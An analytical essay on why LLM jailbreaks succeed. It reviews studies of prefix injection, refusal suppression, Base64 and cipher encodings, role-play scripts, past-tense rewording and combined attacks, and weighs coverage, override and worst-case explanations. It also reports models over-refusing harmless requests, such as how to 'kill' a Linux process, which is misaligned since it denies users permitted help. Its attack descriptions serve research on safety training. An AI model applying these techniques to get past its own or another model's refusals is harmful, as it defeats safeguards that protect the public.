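# Do jailbreaks work because safety training generalizes poorly?

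## What jailbreaks are and why they might work

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks have circulated since the first popular chatbots appeared, and researchers disagree about why they work. Many think that safety training, the stage that teaches refusal, covers too few kinds of input, so refusal does not carry over to requests that look different. Others think refusal does carry over but something stronger outweighs it. Still others think a determined searcher can always find inputs on which a neural network fails. Collecting more varied training examples makes sense if the first view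 is right, but may largely waste money if either of the others is.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the same prediction objective but uses requests paired with good answers as the data, so the model answers "Paris".

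Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers the way those people would. The language model then generates answers of its own, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Pushed too far, this produces text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so developers also penalize drift from the starting point. The quantity they maximize is

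E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward score, π the model in training and π₀ the model as it stood before this stage. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model: it works straight from the pairs, widening the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

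Safety training applies these tools to harmful requests. Refusals serve as the example answers in fine-tuning or as the preferred answers in preference pairs. Anthropic had some crowdworkers pick the most helpful answer, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and ranked them (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*). This training uses much less data than pretraining. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, Lambert gives roughly 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Those totals cover everything OpenAI wanted to teach, including refusal. Later recipes use much more data. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, uses about a million examples and a million preference pairs.

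The usual side effect of stronger safety training is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Around 2023, some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, even though "kill" is the ordinary command for stopping a program. They had apparently learned to refuse requests containing that word, when the developers wanted them to refuse harmful requests. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, since the choice of data and the standing instructions given to the deployed model also mattered.

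### Scoring a jailbreak

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe a jailbreak as an attack that modifies a prompt P, which asks for something the model was trained to avoid, into a new prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model responds to P′ with an on-topic answer to P. It fails if the model refuses, and garbled or off-topic output is classed separately as "unclear". *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) expresses the same idea using a function f for the model, which refuses the harmful request x. The attacker turns x into an x′ for which f(x′) falls in the set of unsafe responses. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read outputs, while a white-box attacker also has the model's weights or internal states.

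A judge decides whether a response counts as unsafe. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases to check for, or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer the judge counts as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this rate ignores how many attempts each request took. One published comparison gave one method 392 tries per request and another method a single try. They also gave Llama 2 7B 160 unaltered requests from an earlier benchmark, up to 50 times each, with very random sampling. According to their judge, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The comparison is rough, because the judges differed and some of the 160 requests were barely harmful,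 but it makes many headline rates look less impressive.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. An attack that translates the request into a language with little training data scored 96.0% with a judge that checks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language-model judge that rates whether the answer is specific and convincing. When they read 50 of the responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Anyone relying on the 96.0% score would mistake it for strong evidence that safety training generalizes poorly to rare languages. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which checks six judges against human labels, also treats the choice of judge as a separate source of variation.

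A judge with decent accuracy can still mislead. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(true positive rate) · α + (false positive rate) · (1 − α)

and both error rates can change from one model to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two systems each fail on exactly half the requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. The same can happen to one model before and after extra safety training, if the training changes the style of its answers.

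### Unfamiliar inputs and hostile search

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it later receives. Ordinarily, nobody intends it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets of such unintended shifts and sorts them into two types, with some mixtures. In the first type, the new inputs come from a source absent from training, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals has to work at another. In the second, the sources stay the same but their proportions change, which exposes weakness on groups that were rare in training. One model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

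Safety data show the second pattern too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) labels the prompts in a safety training set and in three common safety tests by type of harm. Categories that each make up less than 5% of the training data together account for 14% of that data but 39% of the test prompts. A simple classifier could tell training prompts from test prompts almost perfectly (a score of at least 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Test prompts of this kind are plain harmful requests, so the shift exists even when no attacker has altered the prompts.

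Adversarial selection differs in that somebody tries inputs and keeps the ones that make the model fail. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that safety training improves average behaviour in typical use but leaves models open to targeted manipulation. Earlier research on image classifiers made the same distinction. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) separates resistance to small hostile changes from resistance to larger shifts in the data, and notes conflicting results on whether improving one worsens the other. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) argues that it can. Gains on artificial tests may also fail to carry over to real ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), methods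 that helped with artificially altered images gave little or no consistent gain on natural shifts.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two problems differ. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests of a familiar kind, and its failures are random. Someone who asks once will almost certainly be refused. Someone who asks n times gets at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392. If the developers cut the failure rate a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, the chance over 392 tries drops to about 4%, but someone using a script could send 7,000 requests and have about an even chance of getting a harmful answer.

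Real failures are less evenly spread across requests than this. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of success separately for each request and found it near zero for many requests, while others succeeded often. Real attackers also learn from near misses, so they can do better than blind repetition. Still, the example contains no unfamiliar input, so a successful search is weak evidence that safety training generalizes poorly. Showing poor generalization requires evidence that refusal fails more often on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, given the same number of tries and a judge that works equally well on both.

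### Three explanations

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. For each prompt, the best possible π gives an answer its old probability under π₀, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. If there are only two possible answers, refusing and complying, this becomes

odds of refusing = (odds under π₀) × exp((r_refuse − r_comply)/β)

Actual training only approximates this formula, but it helps distinguish the explanations. If the invented model starts with even odds of refusing and safety training multiplies those odds by 99, it then refuses 99% of the time.

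According to the **coverage account**, safety training does not generalize to inputs unlike its training data. In the formula, the multiplier of 99 holds for familiar requests but shrinks to 1 for strange ones, which returns the model to even odds. The model's general abilities must also extend to the strange input, or the attacker gets nonsense. Wei and colleagues named this combination mismatched generalization. It resembles goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, expresses the idea as an inequality in which an attack image is at least as close to the pretraining data as to the safety data. The inequality is a conceptual approximation, and nobody has measured it on the private safety data of commercial models.

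On the **override account**, safety training applies to the input, but other trained tendencies outweigh it. Safety training still multiplies the odds of refusal by 99, but the attacker has phrased the request so that the starting odds favour complying by 99 to 1, which again gives even odds. An attack success rate of 50% per try therefore fits both accounts equally well. Wei and colleagues call this problem competing objectives and trace it to the training objective itself. InstructGPT's objective includes the KL term and a term that rewards good prediction of pretraining text, so even safety training trades safety against the model's earlier tendencies. They argue that a bigger model or dataset doesn't remove this trade-off.

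On the **worst-case account**, jailbreaks work because a search can find inputs that make a neural network fail, even among familiar kinds of input. The learned boundary between refusing and complying is slightly wrong in many places, even if the training data covers every kind of input and no tendency competing with refusal is especially strong. Research on adversarial training makes a related distinction between errors on unaltered inputs and the extra errors on inputs close to them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of adversarial research, describes one version of the worst-case view, in which adversarial examples follow from a network's limited resistance to random noise.

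The worst-case account is easily confused with the coverage account. Peláez-González and colleagues list "lack of robustness" as a third cause of jailbreaks beside the two from *Jailbroken*, but they attribute it to regions of harmful content with too few training examples, which is a coverage problem on a finer scale. To be a real alternative, the worst-case account has to claim that the failures would persist even with plentiful examples. It also doesn't fit many actual jailbreaks well. Classic adversarial examples cause errors through changes that mean little to a person, while jailbreaks release abilities the model already has, tend to be readable, and can often be built without regard to the particular request, as Wei and colleagues observe. Scattered small errors are a natural explanation for optimized strings of gibberish but a poor one for a role-play story that works on many different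 requests.

### What each explanation predicts

The last column of the table lists outcomes that all three accounts expect. Observing one of those does nothing to choose between them.

| Test | Coverage account | Override account | Worst-case account | Expected by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the missing kind of example to the safety data | Fresh attacks of that kind fail; similar kinds weaken | Little gain, unless the examples also strengthen refusal in general | A fresh search within the same kind still succeeds | The exact attacks in the new data stop working |
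| Give safety more weight, with the same data | Little gain on unfamiliar inputs | Many kinds of attack weaken together | Searches take longer and still succeed | Over-refusal rises |
| Try unseen attack types | Success grows with distance from the safety data | Success depends on pressure to comply, however familiar the input | Success depends on the number and quality of tries | Some unseen types succeed |
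| Look for recognition of harm inside the model | Weak or absent during a jailbreak | Present, and refusal does not follow | No firm prediction | Nothing |
| Use a jailbreak on another model (transfer) | Works where the safety data have the same gaps | Works where the training goals are similar | Works where the networks learned similar features | Some jailbreaks transfer |

Much of the commonly cited evidence falls in the last column. New attack types keep appearing, and developers keep patching old ones. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that optimized suffixes, which are strings a search program appends to a request, transfer between model families. Each account can explain all of these findings. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak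 as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same but a change of wording stops the model from refusing. This description is accurate and also fits the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the wording has that effect.

The row on internal recognition looks the most promising. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) concludes from earlier attacks that resistance depends partly on recognizing a risk behind an unfamiliar surface, and researchers can look for such recognition in a model's internal activity. But the coverage account could still explain why a model recognizes a harmful request and complies anyway. Pretraining may teach a model to recognize harm in almost any form, while safety training connects that recognition to refusal only for familiar forms. The failure of generalization would then be in the step from recognition to refusal.

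Adding jailbreak examples to the training data is also not a clean test, because it both shows the model new kinds of input and teaches it to refuse under pressure, which could raise the multiplier everywhere. To isolate coverage, an experimenter would need to hold the amount of safety training fixed and change only its variety. To isolate override, they would need to keep the data fixed and change only β or the reward for refusing.

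Two recent papers report results that can support both accounts. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies harmful text that breaks off partway, inviting the model to finish it. Tuning a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished text made it more vulnerable to most other kinds, which fits the coverage account. But the tuning helped more with complete prompts than with the unfinished ones it targeted. The paper attributes this entirely to override, because an abrupt refusal goes against the model's pretrained tendency to continue text coherently. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) aims to confirm mismatched generalization by combining attack techniques that a model resists one at a time. A combination is further from the training data than its parts, but it also gives the model more reasons to comply, so the override account would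 also have predicted that the combined attacks would succeed.

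## Attacks built to test the two proposed causes

The terms "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization" come from experiments that Wei and colleagues ran in April and May 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The researchers built attacks around each proposed cause and checked whether they worked, because the models were proprietary and they could not inspect the safety data for gaps.

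### Two families of attack

Competing-objectives attacks set refusal against something else that training rewards. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with an eager opening sentence. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening. Refusals rarely follow such openings in ordinary text, so the model, trained to predict likely text, continues with the answer. Refusal suppression relies more on instruction following. The attacker gives the model a list of rules that bans apologies, disclaimers and words common in refusals. Wei and colleagues also classify the role-play scripts then circulating online as competing-objectives attacks, because those scripts combine dense instructions for playing a character with a fixed opening label.

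Mismatched-generalization attacks put the request in a form that pretraining covers and safety training probably doesn't. The main example is Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which makes an English sentence look like random characters. Large models learn it from web text. Other attacks use ROT13 (a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places), split sensitive words into pieces, or hide the request among unrelated tasks.

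The researchers tested 30 methods, including a control that left the request unaltered, on 32 harmful requests. Sixteen were the harmful examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the other 16 came from Anthropic's red-teaming data (records of people trying to provoke bad answers). The companies had used such examples to guide their safety training, so the content of the requests was probably familiar to the models even where the form was not. The researchers labelled all 2,970 answers by hand. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 more requests, written by GPT-4, that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. They did not look at these requests until they had collected the answers, to avoid tuning the attacks to them.

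The strongest attack on GPT-4 combined an eager opening, refusal suppression, Base64, rules about style and a request for website content. It succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On the 317 requests, it succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model. Because that result allows up to 28 different attacks per request, it is better evidence of what a persistent attacker can do than of any one weakness.

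### Taking the attacks apart

An ablation removes or changes one part of an attack to see whether that part matters. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got a harmful answer, so each request accounts for about three percentage points.

| Version of the attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Eager opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
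| Neutral opening ("Hello!") | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Rules suppressing refusal | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| The same rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules about style only | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 reply only | 6% | 3% | 0% |

Both versions of prefix injection dictate how the answer starts, so the difference between their results comes from what the opening says. This fits the override account. But on GPT-4 the two versions worked on seven and two requests, a gap small enough that it could be chance, and on Claude neither worked. The coverage account can also explain the result. If safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer (shallow safety alignment), the model has had little training in refusing after an opening that agrees to help.

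On GPT-4, refusal suppression succeeded on eight requests and its inverted version on none, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the inverted rules encourage the model to apologize and add disclaimers, so they are not a neutral control. The style rules are a better control because they use the same list format but restrict only things like punctuation and word length. They did about as well as refusal suppression on GPT-4 and better on the other two models, so banning the vocabulary of refusal may not be what makes refusal suppression work. Wei and colleagues also explain the style rules by override, arguing that a model's refusals are professionally worded and so unlikely to appear in such a style. An equally reasonable explanation is that safety training contained few refusals written that way.

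The Base64 rows matter most, because Base64 is the standard example of mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but on GPT-4 that rests on three requests against two, and on Claude the order is reversed. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 still refused 88% of the time and Claude 97%. Both could read the format, since both correctly answered a harmless test question encoded the same way. In one case GPT-4 wrote out the decoded question, which was about money laundering, and then declined to answer it.

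If an unfamiliar input were enough to stop a model from refusing, encoding the request alone should have caused most of the failures. It did have some effect on GPT-4, where sending the encoded text with no instructions succeeded on 16% of requests. The companies may also have trained on Base64 requests already, which outsiders can't check. But refusal failed far more often when the reply was encoded too. Perhaps safety training never included refusals in Base64, which would be a coverage failure on the output side. Or perhaps a model that has started an encoded answer tends to continue it. Wei and colleagues connect the effect of encoded output to the property that prefix injection exploits, so the best-known example of mismatched generalization seems to involve some override as well. Nobody appears to have repeated these ablations on later models.

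### Two comparisons that favour coverage

Comparing the models gives better support for the coverage account. Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play scripts from a jailbreak-sharing site. On GPT-4, the best script succeeded on 75% of requests and two others on about half. On Claude v1.3, three of the four never succeeded. The fourth succeeded on 9%, or three requests, according to their tables, although they write that every role-play attack scored 0% on Claude.

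The paper cites evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. If so, the training worked against role play but did not generalize far to other attacks. Claude still gave harmful answers to 47% of requests hidden among unrelated tasks and to 59% of those with split-up words, a pattern the coverage account predicts. Claude also refused a harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", inside two of the four role-play scripts, as if it had learned to refuse those scripts even when the request was harmless.

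The override account does not easily explain the same result. Wei and colleagues classify role-play scripts as exploiting competing objectives, yet targeted safety training seems to have stopped nearly all of them. The account could still hold if the extra training made refusal strong enough to outweigh the competing objective whenever a role-play script appears. The comparison also isn't controlled, because Claude and GPT-4 differ in much more than their role-play data.

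The other comparison is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With both request and reply in Base64, GPT-3.5 gave a harmful answer 3% of the time and an unclear one 91% of the time, and it also failed the unicorn question. The attack failed on GPT-3.5 because the model could not read the request. GPT-4 could read the requests and answered 34% of them. The attack also depends on reading ability in open-weight models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excluded Llama 3.1 8B from its Base64 test because the model could not decode Base64. Two larger Qwen2.5 models gave harmful answers to roughly a fifth of 150 encoded requests.

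This supports the coverage account's claim that a model's abilities must extend to the strange input before a jailbreak can use it. But under any account, an attack should fail if the model can't understand it, and the result doesn't explain why GPT-4 complied once it had read the request. GPT-4 had also received different safety training from GPT-3.5 and was more resistant to role play. One role-play script's success rate fell from 97% on GPT-3.5 to 75% on GPT-4, and another's fell from 66% to zero.

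### From a useful principle to a cause

Wei and colleagues say they validated the two failure modes "functionally", by using them to construct new jailbreaks, and they acknowledge that this confirmation is indirect. A principle can lead to attacks that work for reasons other than the one it proposes. For example, someone who believed that models comply when they are confused would also think of ciphers, split words and distracting tasks, and could claim the same successes as support.

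Failed attacks are also hard to interpret. Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking symbols, succeeded on 9% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude. The safety data may have included leetspeak, or refusal may have generalized to it. Without a measure of how much each attack differs from the safety data, the coverage account is consistent with both success and failure.

Later researchers have still kept the two failure modes as categories. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, classifies prefix injection as competing objectives and Base64 as mismatched generalization. This is convenient, but it sorts attacks by how they look. Finding that "mismatched-generalization attacks" work well on some model therefore shows that ciphers and similar disguises work on it, but gives little evidence about why.

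Statistical methods have not settled the question either. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) tests 100 attack templates with 50 harmful requests on seven models, for 35,000 attempts in total. The researchers described the prompts by 37 readable features and used an algorithm to infer which features directly cause success. Two of the direct causes it identified were "Positive Character" and "Number of Task Steps". Even if the algorithm is right, neither feature shows which of the two proposed causes is responsible. A request with many steps could succeed because it is unlike the safety data or because it gives the model more instructions to obey.

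### Combined attacks

Attacks that combine techniques are often the strongest but the least useful for telling the two causes apart. The attack that reached 94% on GPT-4 used techniques from both families in one prompt. Real attackers also combine techniques. In the red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, most conversations used several. Participants presented a request as innocent 51 times without any other technique and 240 times alongside others.

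A combined attack can have a high success rate without its parts reinforcing each other. On GPT-4, prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests. If their successes were independent, at least one of the three would work on about 62% of requests, but the single prompt that combined them worked on 56%. On Claude, the same calculation gives 47% and the combined prompt worked on 66%, so the parts may have reinforced each other there.

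*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, from April 2026, argues that combined attacks are evidence for mismatched generalization because the model resists each technique separately. Its target is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to rank instructions by their source and to reason about safety before answering. The attack combines a layout that contrasts good and bad responses as if for teaching, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own answer.

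The researchers wrote ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm, and used automated and human judgement to decide which responses were harmful.

| Elements used | Categories with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 of 7 (14.3%) |
| Contrast and persona | 2 of 7 (28.6%) |
| Persona and self-rating | 3 of 7 (42.9%) |
| Contrast and self-rating | 5 of 7 (71.4%) |
| All three | 5 of 7 (71.4%) |

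The main result is the rise in attack success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. The researchers define this rate as a share of responses, but these figures are shares of seven categories. They don't explain how many of a category's ten prompts had to succeed, so a category where one prompt worked might count the same as one where all ten did. Their argument also requires that the model resist each element separately, but they report only the contrast element by itself, so they can't show this for the persona or the self-rating. Adding the persona to the other two elements did not raise the success rate, and they tested these combinations on only one model.

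Another problem with this interpretation is that the contrast element is an educational framing, which the study's own summary of Wei and colleagues lists as an example of competing objectives. The study gives a different explanation for its results, based on limited capacity: several demanding tasks at once use up the model's "cognitive resources" and leave too little for judging safety. This could be true even if the safety data covered every combination. The researchers did not measure how the model divided its reasoning between the tasks. The study shows that some combinations can succeed where one of their parts mostly fails, which Wei and colleagues had already found in 2023.

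Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested 2026 models with attacks built by combining 67 known techniques. They asked each model separately whether the plain requests were harmful. Grok 4.5 classified or blocked 359 of 360 as harmful, but still gave harmful answers to many of the combined attacks. This rules out the explanation that it complied because it considered the underlying requests acceptable. The researchers asked only about the plain versions, so Grok 4.5 may still have failed to recognize the disguised requests as harmful.

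### Does scale help?

Wei and colleagues argue that making models bigger will fix neither cause. The conflict between objectives remains in a larger model. They expect scale to worsen mismatched generalization unless developers also broaden safety training, because every new ability gives attackers another way to express a request. For example, they note that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13 and suggest that GPT-5 might.

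They were right that new abilities would keep making new disguises possible. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Haiku lost an average of 33.1% of its usual performance under the jailbreaks, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. These results also bear on the quality of harmful answers, which the 2023 experiments did not grade. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and rare languages often got poorer answers than the low refusal rates suggested. This drop in quality offers some protection, but it seems to be shrinking as models improve.

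It is unclear whether refusal has improved as much as capability. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 models on 50 harmful requests written in a cipher and found that safety fell as model size increased from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. However, the smallest model may have been safer partly because it didn't understand the requests.

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, went further and invented new codes. Their prompts first teach the model a random code through a practice conversation, then make the harmful request in it. With up to six codes per request, this succeeded on 94% of 50 requests to Claude 3 Opus. Eleven older encodings, including Base64 and ROT13, no longer worked on any of the requests, even though trying all eleven gave the attack more chances. This is much as the coverage account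 predicts. The test isn't clean, though, because the researchers tuned the difficulty of the codes to each model and the model also replied in code, which had made a large difference with Base64.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their success rates don't show this clearly. On a larger set of 320 requests, the attack's success rate was 82% for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model tested, compared with 78% for Claude 3 Opus and 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 64% for GPT-4o mini and 59% for the larger GPT-4o.

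Results are also mixed for attacks in readable language. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) found that larger models in the same family were more vulnerable to an attack based on contrasting questions, by about 8 to 12 percentage points on average, and attributed this to their being better at following instructions. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), which manipulates the conversation history, found the same trend in most model families but the opposite in Llama 3. The researchers suspect this is because the largest Llama 3 model had newer safety data.

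Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, give some reason to take that suspicion seriously. They attacked models with optimized strings of gibberish. Among models they had trained to classify text but had not given safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to fool. Among safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, each larger model was harder to break. They think this is because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. If so, Wei and colleagues were right that size alone is not enough, but this matters less because developers usually increase size and safety training together.

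Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't detect harmful requests written in it. They also expected attackers to use the models themselves to find ways to disguise requests. When asked to obscure a request, Claude v1.3 sometimes used Base64 without being told to, and GPT-4 came up with leetspeak in Spanish.

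Content filters still have trouble reading encoded requests. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested the base models behind two widely used filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Neither recovered any of the test texts from Base64, and they recovered only 2% and 0% from ROT13. For known encodings, a developer can fix this by decoding the text before filtering it, and Timm and colleagues recommend filters that understand Base64 and ROT13. These measures help much less against a code that the attacker invents for a single conversation. A model that can read a harmful request can also still answer it. In 2023, GPT-4 had to both decode the Base64 and refuse, and it still answered a third of the requests when both the request and the reply were encoded.

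## Whether refusal survives rewording, translation and new formats

When a request encoded in Base64 or an invented code succeeds, its unfamiliar form may not be the only cause, because decoding is a task in itself. A cleaner test of the coverage account changes only the wording or format of the request, keeping its meaning and adding no persona, rules or dictated opening. If the model then stops refusing, the override account is a weaker explanation, because nothing in the prompt obviously pushes the model to comply.

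### Changing the tense

The best-known test of this kind changes the tense. For *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories of harm. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as questions about the past, so a request for instructions became a question about how people used to do the thing. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if any answer was harmful. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives success rates according to GPT-4, one of their three judges.

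| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

R2D2, an open-weight model trained to resist optimized suffixes, did worst, although it also refused direct requests least reliably. The other judges were stricter on most models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, instructed to look for specific harmful details, the success rate of past-tense requests was 65% for GPT-4o, 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% for R2D2. With a rule-based judge, it was 73% for GPT-4o. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it was large on most models under all three judges.

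Repeated attempts explain little of this success. On GPT-4o, the first rewording alone succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 1% for direct requests. This is hard to reconcile with the worst-case account, in which attackers have to search for the model's errors, because the rewording was one mechanical change that the researchers had not tuned for GPT-4o.

The 57% figure must also average over many requests that GPT-4o answers readily in the past tense and some that it refuses almost every time. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, a request would fail all 20 attempts with probability 0.43²⁰, or about one in 21 million. All 100 requests should then have succeeded, but 12 did not. A request with a 3% chance per attempt would fail all 20 about 54% of the time. Even the requests that GPT-4o almost always refuses may succeed with more attempts. On a different set of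 50 requests, Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 100 attempts each and succeeded on all 50.

On most of the models, the attack nearly always worked for hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers suggest that these requests contain more obvious warning words, which can trigger a refusal. They also noticed that the attack was less effective for very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. This may be because asking how people did something in the past is a natural way to request a method but an odd way to request a poem.

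Besides changing the tense, the rewording turns a command into a question and replaces the user's own project with something other people did. The future-tense version makes the same two changes, so it serves as a rough control. On GPT-4o, it raised success from 1% to 61%, which suggests that much of the past-tense result on that model comes from asking a question about other people. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the future tense reached only 5% and the past tense 53%, so the past tense itself seems to matter for that model. A present-tense question about what people do now would have separated these effects better, but the experiment didn't include one.

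### Later models

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, ran a similar test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 60 harmful prompts about crimes and abuses familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes, tampering with electricity meters and making a type of homemade gun. They tested each prompt in English and Hausa and in four time frames, which gave 1,440 answers across the three models. The prompts succeeded 60.0% of the time in the present tense, 84.4% in the past, 42.8% in the future and 71.9% when they mixed past and future.

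Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. On a sample of 270, it agreed with human experts 86.7% of the time, and it missed harmful answers more often than it flagged harmless ones. The models' high rate of answering present-tense requests is a bigger concern than the judge's errors. They answered most of these plain requests, some of which were about things like cheating in exams, so many of the prompts may be borderline. Wording might affect a model more on such prompts than on a request for a weapon.

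These models were safer with future-tense prompts than with present-tense ones, whereas the 2024 models were much less safe with future-tense prompts than with direct requests. One likely reason for the difference is that Said and Sani's present-tense prompts were often already questions, so their comparison comes closer to changing only the time frame. It still shows a gap of more than 40 percentage points between past and future tense.

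Past-tense rewording also works on models that produce images. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports success rates of 83% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% for the open model SD-XL. The future tense was again less effective. But the attack does much more than change the tense. It adds historical detail after a refusal and makes the request more harmful after an acceptable answer. The paper also gives average success rates of 33.8% without this adaptation and 62.3% with it, but doesn't explain why these are lower than the rates above. SD-XL has comparatively weak safety filters, so its 100% rate is weak evidence about refusal training.

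### Is a question about the past more innocent?

All of this counts as a failure of generalization only if the reworded request deserves the same refusal, and perhaps it doesn't. Students, novelists and historians ask how people did terrible things, and a model that always refused them would be nearly useless for history. On this view, answering reflects a reasonable judgment that the person asking probably means no harm.

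A simple calculation shows how such a judgement could work. Suppose a fraction p of the people who send a message intend harm, answering one of them does harm H, and answering anyone else brings a benefit B. Answering is then worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) · B > p · H

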